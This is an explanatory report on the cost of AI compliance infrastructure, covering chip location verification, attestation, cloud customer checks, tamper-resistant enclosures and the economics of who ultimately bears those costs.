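# Who pays for AI compliance infrastructure, and how the cost affects adoption

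## What AI compliance infrastructure is and who could pay for it

AI compliance infrastructure is the hardware, software and inspection arrangements that let a third party verify that companies and governments follow rules on AI. It includes cryptographic keys inside AI chips, cloud companies' checks on their customers, and developers' tests of their models. Most of these rules are recent. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models.

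Suppose an American company designs a chip, another firm builds it into a server, and a startup in Malaysia buys the server. Since 19 November 2026 a sale like this has generally needed a US export licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, because the US government regards Malaysia as a likely route for chips on their way to China. Six months after the sale, an inspector could check in person whether the chip is still in Malaysia, or a nearby computer could send it a signal and time the answer. The chip designer, the server maker, the startup, the startup's customers or the American taxpayer could pay for the check. The choice affects compliance as well as fairness, because a firm that pays for a check and gets none of the benefit has a reason to do the check badly or to buy chips that nobody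 checks.

### The chain from designer to user

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). Many more companies join the supply chain once the chips are made. Nvidia typically does not assemble the servers that hold its chips or sell them to the final customer, according to Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025). A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it. Some of these middlemen exist because they know a local market. For example, International Computer Concepts, a reseller in Illinois, built up customers in Southeast Asia and then opened a regional hub in Malaysia.

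The company that ends up running the chip is often a cloud provider, which rents computing power to others. A cloud provider whose main business is renting out AI chips is called a neocloud. Its customers include AI labs, which develop models and sell access to end users. A person typing a question into a chatbot may therefore be six or seven transactions away from the chip's designer.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that each of those transactions is a chance for diversion. A server company may unknowingly sell to a buyer in China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips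 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but such estimates rest on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

The structure of the supply chain affects who could pay, because the company that can install a mechanism most cheaply is often not the one best placed to operate it. A chip designer can put a mechanism into every chip at once but may never deal with the customer. The neocloud that does deal with the customer has no say in the chip's design.

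### How the mechanisms work

*Attestation* is a device's signed statement of what it is and what software it runs. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a security module in the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the device, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. The device then measures its own state, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs the measurement with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the measurement came from that device and wasn't altered on the way. The private key must stay secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign anything. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia keeps its key on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove.

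*Location verification* means checking where a chip is, either by inspection or by timing how long it takes to answer a signal. GPS is unreliable for this because smugglers can fake its signals, and real ones often fail to get through the walls of a data centre. The timing method uses trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server records how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

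The arithmetic is short. No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

*d* ≤ 300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t*.

Suppose that the landmark server stands in Singapore, the chip sits in Kuala Lumpur some 300 kilometres away, and the reply takes 4 milliseconds. The chip must then lie within 600 kilometres of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a chip there could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds, so the measurement rules out Shenzhen and indeed all of China. It does not rule out Indonesia, whose nearest islands are a short ferry ride from Singapore. (In practice signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light and take indirect routes, so the true distance is usually well inside the limit.)

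A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up. Delaying the reply to 40 milliseconds widens the radius to 6,000 kilometres, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. That makes the result inconclusive rather than falsely clearing the smuggler, and a regulator may well find the delay itself suspicious. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a cloud chip in which the measured times ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early case for the method, the think tank IAPS argued that timing is much less precise than GPS but hard to fake, and precise enough for export control.

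Existing chips have the hardware for this, so the designer mostly needs to write a firmware update. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Somebody must also run the landmark servers and follow up on alarms. Avellar (2026), a co-author of the same study, notes in its summary that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has plugged them in, which is a serious gap if diversion happens between sales.

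*Confidential computing* protects data and models while a chip processes them, inside a sealed region of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read. Commercially, it reassures customers who do not fully trust their cloud provider. For compliance, a lab could use it to show a regulator that it avoided a certain dataset, or ran a certain safety test, without handing over the model. The H100 has dedicated circuits that encrypt traffic between a single chip and its host computer. O'Gara and colleagues thought that protecting many chips working together would probably also require such circuits on the links between chips. A chip designer has to pay for these circuits long before it knows which buyers want the feature.

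Cloud providers carry out *customer identity checks*, which banks call "know your customer". The checks cover who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who its key people are and what it wants the computing power for (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). They are technically easy, but a customer that one provider refuses can spread its work over several others.

Until November 2026, American export law gave providers little reason to check who their customers were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Data centres abroad could therefore rent computing power to customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*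 (2026). The new rule requires a licence when a seller knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Nvidia's H200 rates below 21,000 units, so the threshold amounts to at least 570 such chips. A provider near that threshold now has to know who its customers' parent companies are. The rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters, according to the text quoted by Johnson in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

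At the far end of the chain, AI labs run *filters*, programs that scan users' requests and a model's answers for forbidden material, and *evaluations*, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities. A filter runs on every request, so its cost grows with use, whereas an evaluation costs about the same however many people later use the model. In Britain, the AI Security Institute evaluates models by agreement with their developers, while EU law requires risk assessments and incident reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari observes that regulators in both places lack an independent technical means of checking the computing figures that developers report.

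### Four ways to allocate the cost

The party that performs a check may not be the one that pays for it. Avellar names three parties that could check chip exports: BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS (no such accreditation exists yet). Any of them could charge someone else for the check.

Under *voluntary adoption*, a company pays because it expects a return. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two possible returns for chip designers. Governments that can see where chips are might let companies sell them to more countries, and a designer could use the same mechanism to enforce its own terms of service, such as against customers who buy cheap gaming chips to train AI. But a company will spend only as much as its own return justifies, and that return doesn't include the benefit to national security.

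A *mandate* is a legal duty to install or operate a mechanism. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create one for exported AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says companies rather than the government would have to prove where the chips are.

Licence conditions can bind companies much as a statute does, though less visibly. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a path for selling H200-class chips to China, which it had until then refused under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and it may not profit from the sale except through its testing fees. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and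 submit the buyer's procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users. An application without the certification falls back under the presumption of denial, so in practice a company that wants to sell these chips in China has to accept the terms. BIS estimated the added burden at 28.3 hours, assuming 100 more applications a year. That estimate covers paperwork but not the laboratory's fees or the buyer's guards, which are surely the larger part of the cost.

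A *subsidy* moves the cost to the public. A government can reimburse companies, commit to buying compliant equipment, or send its own inspectors. For chip exports, the small size of BIS limits the last option. Avellar judges that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not be enough for the agency to carry out its duties, so she favours methods in which private companies do much of the work. Unless Congress provides more money, this shortfall alone will probably push American policy towards mandates.

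A *liability shift* is a rule that moves a loss to the party that has not adopted a protective technology. For example, if smuggled chips turn up in Shenzhen, the law could fine a reseller that sold them without location verification but excuse one that had it switched on. Resellers don't have to buy the mechanism, but they have a reason to if it costs less than the expected fine. This works only if someone can trace the chips back to the reseller and the reseller has enough assets to pay, which a shell company does not.

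Real arrangements mix voluntary and compulsory measures. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its free tracking software, a requirement Nvidia chose to impose.

### First payers, final bearers and adoption

The software in that last example is free, but using it takes staff time, as do the surrounding licence procedures. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive of International Computer Concepts said that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the new US export rules, and called it time-consuming. Economists call the continuing cost of a mechanism after purchase, including staff time and lost performance, its *running cost*. This cost may fall on a different company from the one that paid for the installation.

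A company that pays the cost can then pass some or all of it on by raising its prices. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost increase that appears in the price charged to the next buyer. If a mechanism adds $100 to the cost of a server and the server maker raises its price by $60, pass-through is 60 percent. The neocloud that buys the server may recover part of the $60 from the labs that rent it, and the labs may do the same with their customers. *Incidence* describes who ends up worse off because of the cost, regardless of who paid it first. This can include people who pay nothing, such as a startup that gives up on buying chips because the price has risen. A law can specify who pays first, but it has much less control over who ends up worse off.

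A mechanism can be present but useless, so *uptake* is counted here in three ways: whether the mechanism is installed, switched on, and relied upon. Advanced AI chips already contain the keys for attestation, so installation is high, but far fewer owners may have switched the function on. A mechanism counts as relied upon only if somebody, such as a regulator, seller or insurer, makes decisions based on the result. A policy that pays for installation may not increase the other two counts.

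*Evasion* means avoiding a rule by disabling, faking or bypassing the compliance mechanism, or by moving to equipment or places that it does not cover. Examples include staging a video tour of a data centre for a remote inspection and splitting a large job among several cloud providers to stay below a threshold. Every dollar that compliance adds to the price of a legitimate chip makes an unchecked one more attractive. A mechanism need not be impossible to beat. Avellar's standard is that it should make evasion more expensive, which seems right for a trade whose participants are after profit, but a government that wants chips for its military may not be put off by the price.

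### What each kind of evidence can show

There is little direct evidence on who pays for AI compliance, and much of it consists of cost models, which multiply assumed prices by assumed quantities. These models can show that one mechanism is cheaper than another over a wide range of assumptions, but not whether any company will adopt it. Economic theory predicts how buyers and sellers will split a cost, based on how easily each can find alternatives. Price data can test that prediction if the compliance cost is large enough to distinguish from the other factors that affect chip prices.

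The record of what chip designers and cloud providers have installed and required has the advantage of being about AI, but it lacks a comparison. If Nvidia tightens its conditions of sale in the same month as a new federal rule and a smuggling scandal, nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the rule or the scandal caused the change.

Field experiments solve this problem by assigning arrangements to firms at random, for example by letting some firms choose their own inspector while an outside body assigns inspectors to the others. The arrangement is then the only plausible cause of a difference between the groups. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI chips, though, and a result from small polluting factories may not apply to a handful of very large companies. Natural experiments use ordinary policy changes instead. Researchers compare a state where a rule takes effect with a neighbour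 where it doesn't, or products made before and after a rule's cutoff date. Their conclusions hold only to the extent that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike.

Case histories follow one technology over many years, and they are the only evidence that covers its whole course from optional feature to universal equipment, including later tampering. Because several causes usually act at once, a history can show that a mandate came before adoption and that manufacturers complained about the cost, but not whether the technology would have spread anyway.

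## What the mechanisms cost: engineering estimates and simulations

Compliance has three kinds of cost. Designing a mechanism is a one-off expense, which a chip designer can spread over every chip it sells. Extra circuits or a sealed case raise the cost of each chip. Running costs continue for as long as the mechanism operates. Researchers have estimated the cost of location checks, which are mostly software, in some detail, but they know much less about the cost of the hardware that would probably be most expensive.

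### Checking where chips are

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections (the owner sends a chip to the inspector), video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security. For instance, a smuggler can fake a GPS signal for as little as $200, according to IAPS.

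The team then compared the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect in each scenario. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

As a rough example, suppose that a data centre should hold 2,000 chips and its owner has secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random from the export records and asks to see those chips has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one missing. A data centre ten times the size would need no larger a sample if the same share of its chips were missing. But the inspector has to visit every site, including those with no missing chips, and return the next year. A timing network reaches every chip that is switched on and connected, and each additional chip adds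 almost nothing to its cost.

Inspectors also have to do more than read labels. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works. Testing makes each visit longer and more expensive.

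CSET's simulation covers so many scenarios that one wrong number is unlikely to change its ranking of the methods. But more runs cannot make up for anything the model leaves out, and the simulation counts detections, which are only leads for investigators. Feldgoise thought location checks would also deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but called the exact amount "unknowable". BIS can therefore use the simulation to decide which method to buy first, but not to estimate how much smuggling the money would prevent. CSET still wants physical inspections as a supplement, because someone has to check suspicious readings in person.

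Researchers disagree about mail-in inspections, in which a chip's owner would get 24 to 48 hours to send it to the nearest US embassy or commercial office. *Near-Term Verification Methods* rates them highly effective and cheap for the inspector, who doesn't have to travel, but CSET doubts their security. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, and one supercomputing centre physically replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 advanced chips a year. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. CSET's doubts look justified if the staff only read the label. They could also power up the chip and check its cryptographic signature, but then every participating embassy would need test equipment.

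IAPS published the first dollar estimate for signal timing in 2024. It estimated that a software scheme with at most several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a footnote, it estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but described these figures as "extremely tentative". At those prices, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years. That total covers machines and data-centre fees, but not firmware engineers or staff to investigate alarms.

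Two years later, *Near-Term Verification Methods* put the cost much higher, at under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. It cites the IAPS paper for both numbers, although IAPS's own summary gives a far smaller total. At IAPS's prices, even $2.5 million a year would run 385 to 1,250 servers. The later range must reflect either a much denser network or a more complete price per server, perhaps including staff and security.

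A denser network would make sense near China. IAPS thought that several landmarks would be enough for all of South America, but that in East Asia each one could cover only a major city or a subregion. Internet routes are part of the reason. IAPS found that a signal between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average for the round trip, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. A reply that slow shows only that a chip is within 53,400 kilometres, which doesn't rule out any place on Earth. An honest owner on a bad route therefore can't prove a chip's location to a distant landmark, so the operator must either build a closer one or send someone to check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that solutions vary with the precision, power, performance and cost required in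 each case.

The two estimates also assume different payers. IAPS assumed a government agency would pay, while *Near-Term Verification Methods* assigns both the firmware and the servers to chip designers and judges the cost low compared with their profits. That is surely true for Nvidia but may not be for a small designer, because a landmark network costs about the same whether it covers ten thousand chips or a million.

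At $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a network covering a million chips would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip annually. If it covered 100,000 chips, the number Nvidia's tracking tool covers according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), it would cost $25 to $125 per chip. Both figures are small compared with the price of the chips. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report of a deal that moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, the value of about 330 chips would cover a year of the most expensive network.

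Neither estimate includes the cost of responding to alarms. If 1 percent of a million chips gave an unclear reading each year, someone would have to investigate 10,000 chips. Some would have an innocent explanation, such as a power cut or a rerouted cable, but finding that out takes staff time at both the regulator and the data centre.

### The official estimate for the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would oblige exporters to use some such mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, puts agency spending under the bill at $12 million over 2026–2031 in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 2026). CBO assumed that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The $12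 million would pay for five years of their work. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and if it didn't, BIS would have to do the work with its existing staff.

CBO did not estimate what the mechanisms would cost exporters, for a legal reason. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, CBO tells Congress whether a bill imposes duties on private companies that cost more than a threshold, which was $214 million in 2026. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and the law does not presume that BIS will grant one, so CBO does not count new licence conditions as "mandates" under the Act, even when the condition is a chip security mechanism. The only private-sector mandate CBO found in the bill would require companies that handle advanced chips without needing a licence to give BIS information on request. CBO expected them to have that information readily available.

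CBO's finding that the bill's private-sector mandate falls below the threshold covers only these requests for information, and would be the same whatever the mechanisms cost exporters. CBO followed the statute, and would have had difficulty estimating the cost of the mechanisms anyway, because the bill leaves BIS to choose among options that could include on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers. The $12 million estimate is the cost of ten officials, not the full cost of the Chip Security Act.

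The estimate also leaves out the revenue sellers would lose when licences are denied and the cost of inspecting data centres. CBO expected BIS to deny more licences under the bill, but counted only the effect on fines, which it put at less than $500,000. Sellers' lost revenue does not affect the federal budget. The ten employees' tasks do not include visiting data centres. If BIS chose physical inspections as the mechanism, the exporter would probably have to pay for them, perhaps by hiring an accredited auditor.

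### What a slowdown costs

A location check, in which a chip occasionally responds to a landmark server, takes almost none of the chip's time. Mechanisms that encrypt or inspect a chip's data run continuously and can slow it down. For an expensive chip, even a small slowdown costs more than the location check.

Take a chip that costs $50,000 and suppose that a mechanism slows it by 5 percent. It now does 95 percent of the work. To get the old amount of work done, the owner needs 1/0.95 = 1.053 chips, or 5.3 percent more, which costs about $2,630 for each chip's worth of work. For a slowdown *s*, the general formula is

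extra cost = price × *s* / (1 − *s*).

The extra chips also need servers and network equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates the cost of whole clusters by multiplying the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the servers, and then by 1.23 to cover the network between them. By this estimate, a $50,000 chip costs about $101,000 installed, not counting the building or electricity.

| Slowdown | Extra chips needed | Extra cost per $50,000 chip | With server and network |
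|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | $50 | $100 |
| 1% | 1.0% | $505 | $1,020 |
| 5% | 5.3% | $2,630 | $5,310 |
| 10% | 11.1% | $5,560 | $11,210 |
| 20% | 25.0% | $12,500 | $25,220 |

Four years of location checks at $12.50 per chip per year cost $50, as much as a 0.1 percent slowdown. A 5 percent slowdown on fewer than 4,600 chips would cost their owners $12 million, which is CBO's entire estimate for the Chip Security Act.

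The calculation holds only if the chips are in constant use. If a neocloud's chips sit idle for a third of the day, it can absorb a 5 percent slowdown by running them a little longer, and its main extra cost is electricity. A lab that uses every chip around the clock bears the full cost.

Confidential computing is the mechanism most likely to cause such a slowdown today. The size of the slowdown depends on how much encrypted traffic passes between the chip and its host computer. A program that loads its data once and then calculates for hours should slow down only a little, while one that keeps moving data back and forth should slow down more. A single percentage for the slowdown is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what program was run.

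It also has less visible drawbacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) noted that Nvidia's version blocked other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly, so a customer that relies on such devices would have to change its setup. Ansari points out that engineers can't update the encryption circuits like software, so if cryptographers abandon the method a circuit uses, the owner has to replace the hardware. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into older sealed regions, such as those in Intel's SGX processors.

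H100 owners can avoid the slowdown by leaving the function off, so a rule that required only installation would add little to their costs.

### Cloud providers and AI labs

Location checks are cheap partly because they don't identify who is using the chip. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell apart two data centres in the same city. A Chinese customer can also use a chip in Malaysia remotely, which only the cloud provider is in a position to notice.

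Providers already hold much of the information they would need. According to Ansari, they record each customer's chip-hours, chip type, power draw and network traffic for billing and to catch fraud. In a scheme that Ansari attributes to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Writing the software to do this is a modest one-off job.

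Checking customers' identities takes continuing staff time, which Ansari does not price. As a rough guide, CBO puts the cost of a federal employee at $240,000 a year. If a compliance specialist costs a neocloud the same, one specialist adds $240 a year per chip at a company with 1,000 chips and $2.40 at a company with 100,000. The larger company will need more specialists, but probably not a hundred times as many, because a few big customers often rent most of the chips. Identity checks are therefore likely to cost small providers more per chip.

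Automatic monitoring also creates work, because an employee has to look into each alarm. Ansari describes classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in tests on cooperative systems. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are AI training of the kind a regulator wants to know about, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of job. It will flag about 48 of the 50 and about 48 of the other 950, so half of the alarms will be false. Customers who disguise their work would make the result worse, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against them.

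Filters are a running cost for AI labs, much like a slowdown. For a lab that spends $1 billion a year answering users, a filter that needs 1 percent as much computing as the model itself would add $10 million a year, and one that needs 20 percent would add $200 million. Labs can reduce this by screening in stages. If a filter that needs 1 percent checks every exchange and sends one in twenty to a filter that needs 20 percent, the total is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 percent. Engineers keep finding such savings, so any measured overhead soon goes out of date. A filter that blocks harmless requests also loses the lab business, and that loss does not appear in its computing bill.

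Proving how a lab trained a model would require a different kind of extra computing. In one method that Ansari reviews, the lab regularly saves snapshots of the unfinished model and records which data it used in between. A verifier then repeats selected stretches of training and checks that they lead from one snapshot to the next. Repeating 1 percent of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million, plus storage for the snapshots. The verifier also needs computers that both it and the lab trust. Yonadav Shavit, who proposed a version of this method for regulators, suggested a neutral cluster, which somebody would have to build and pay for. Shavit considered the main alternative, mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the model, too inefficient at this scale.

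Legal thresholds determine how many labs face such costs. The EU's extra duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, and Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. A developer that trained its largest model with 10²⁴ operations and kept that pace would reach the threshold in about 20 months. The law's total cost can therefore rise for years without the law being amended, as smaller developers become subject to it. Some of them will have far fewer staff than the companies legislators had in mind. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which would give the same developer another 20 months.

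### Sealed and tamper-resistant chips

Software checks may be enough for a company that fears a fine, but a government that wants to verify a rival's promises would need hardware that resists a determined attack by its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors all data passing between the chip and the outside world. The processor can then sign claims about the chip's work, for example that training a certain model took less than a given amount of computing. If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

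The added circuits would be small. Ansari describes a related design by Petrie, in which each of 10,000 security blocks can halt part of a chip's work. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Petrie and Aarne wanted a guarantee processor powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the units.

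Transistor counts are a poor guide to engineering costs, though. If designing and testing the new parts cost $50 million, that would come to $10 per chip for a company that sells five million chips and $2,500 per chip for one that sells 20,000.

A guarantee processor could also slow the chip, because all of the chip's traffic would have to pass through it. Ansari calls the size of this effect an open engineering question that the published literature has not addressed. The slowdown could cost more than the circuits, since even a 1 percent loss costs the owner of a $50,000 chip about $500.

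Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary conditions, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. On a $50,000 chip, those increases would be $500 to $1,000, $2,500 and $10,000. These figures are targets for engineers, not estimates of what the hardware will cost. A design that met the 5 percent target on price could also cost its owner as much again by slowing the chip.

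The enclosure is the hardest part to price. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), engineers could probably adapt existing software and chip designs, but physical protection good enough for treaties may need new design work. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to fit around larger hardware and let much more heat escape.

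Sealing the hardware also makes repairs expensive. If eight chips share an enclosure that nobody can open, one failure may scrap all eight. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the owner would then lose 3.6 percent of its chips annually, which adds nearly $1,600 a year per $50,000 chip. Designers could avoid most of this loss by sealing each chip separately or by letting the other seven keep working after one fails. False alarms are a smaller risk if the sensors are good. If sensors wrongly destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, the average loss would be $50 per chip a year, though the owner of a destroyed chip would lose the full $50,000.

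A cheaper enclosure would only show that someone had opened it, as the seals on nuclear material do. Petrie and Aarne thought it would probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. But it would need inspectors, which would shift part of the expense from the chip's buyer to whoever runs the inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the running cost of inspections, including the economic activity they disrupt, would be lower than, or very roughly similar to, what states already accept for monitoring nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate applies only if the rules are limited to the most computing-intensive work in data centres. Inspecting every office with a few AI chips would cost far more.

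New hardware also takes years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the parts to all leading chip designs, and that older chips would stop being useful for frontier AI another 2.7 to 3.9 years later, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Fitting new parts to existing chips would be quicker. For example, an outside company could replace the card that connects a server to the network with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. An attacker might find this card easier to detach than a built-in part, and somebody would have to pay for the card, its installation and the server's downtime, costs the owner didn't expect when buying the machine.

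## Who ends up bearing the cost: economic theory and price data

Economists who study taxes have worked out how much of a new cost a company can pass on to its customers. Their results also apply to compliance costs, because a seller has the same reason to raise its price whether an extra $100 per chip goes to the government or to an inspector. Anyone who knows how buyers respond to prices can use the theory to calculate the exact amount. For AI chips, people outside the companies can't easily find out how buyers respond, and recent prices are of limited help.

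### Competitive markets

Suppose that many sellers compete and none can set the price alone. A price $1 higher makes buyers want *B* fewer chips and makes sellers offer *A* more. Now a mechanism adds $1 to the cost of every chip, and the price rises by ρ dollars, where ρ is the pass-through. Buyers pay ρ more, so they buy ρ*B* fewer chips. Sellers keep 1 − ρ less from each sale, so they offer (1 − ρ)*A* fewer. The market clears only if the two reductions match:

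ρ*B* = (1 − ρ)*A*, and therefore ρ = *A* / (*A* + *B*) = 1 / (1 + *B*/*A*).

Economists usually write this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1 percent change in price. Buyers and sellers start from the same price and quantity, so the ratio of their elasticities equals *B*/*A*:

ρ = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity),

with the demand elasticity written as a positive number. If demand elasticity is 1 and supply elasticity is 3, pass-through is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 percent. With the two numbers swapped it is 25 percent. The side that finds it harder to cut back bears more of the cost.

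In this model, the split of the cost does not depend on who is legally required to pay. In the 75 percent case, if the seller has to pay a $100 inspection fee, the price rises by $75. If the buyer has to pay it, buyers offer less and the price falls by $25. Either way, the buyer is $75 worse off and the seller $25. Fleeming Jenkin, a Victorian engineer, set out this result in the early 1870s. It assumes that nobody can evade the fee, which is a strong assumption for a trade where smuggling is a problem.

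### Sellers with market power

Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, extended Jenkin's results to sellers that can set their own prices, as Nvidia surely can. The simplest case is a monopolist whose chips cost *c* each to make and who sells *a* − *p* of them at price *p*, so that every extra dollar loses it the same number of sales. (Economists call this linear demand.) Its profit is

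(*p* − *c*)(*a* − *p*).

The monopolist's profit is zero when the price equals its cost per chip, *c*, because it earns nothing on each sale, and zero when the price equals *a*, because nobody buys. Profit peaks halfway between, at *p* = (*a* + *c*)/2, so if *c* rises by $1, the best price rises by 50 cents. The monopolist doesn't pass on the full dollar because a higher price would lose sales that each earn a wide margin.

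Now put a second monopolist between the first one and the final buyers. It buys chips at a wholesale price *w* and resells them at *p* = (*a* + *w*)/2, so it sells (*a* − *w*)/2 of them. The first monopolist therefore also faces a straight-line demand that runs out at *a*, and sets *w* = (*a* + *c*)/2. Putting the two together gives

*p* = (3*a* + *c*)/4.

A $1 increase in the cost of making a chip raises the wholesale price by 50 cents and the final price by 25 cents.

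These fractions depend on the straight line. Suppose instead that every 1 percent increase in price loses the seller *e* percent of its sales, at any price (constant-elasticity demand, with *e* above 1). The most profitable price is then a fixed multiple of cost:

*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1).

With *e* = 3 the multiple is 1.5, so an extra dollar of cost raises the price by $1.50, and two such monopolists in a row raise it by $2.25. A dollar of compliance cost that passes through two monopolists can therefore raise the final price by 25 cents or by $2.25, depending only on the shape of demand.

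A 2012 draft of Weyl and Fabinger's paper covers all these cases with one formula. For a monopolist with a constant cost per unit, ρ = 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* measures how demand bends. It equals 1 for a straight line, 0 if each extra dollar loses the same percentage of the remaining sales, and −1/*e* for constant elasticity. (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer later corrected other formulas in the published paper, which concern new supply entering a market and do not affect these.)

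The shape of demand depends on how much buyers differ. Weyl and Fabinger reason that pass-through will be low for a product that saves every customer about the same amount of money, and high for one that a few customers value far more than the rest. AI chips look more like the second kind, because a lab racing to finish a model may value a chip at several times what a university would pay. This is a guess about buyers, though, and pass-through could differ between training chips and the cheaper chips companies use to run finished models.

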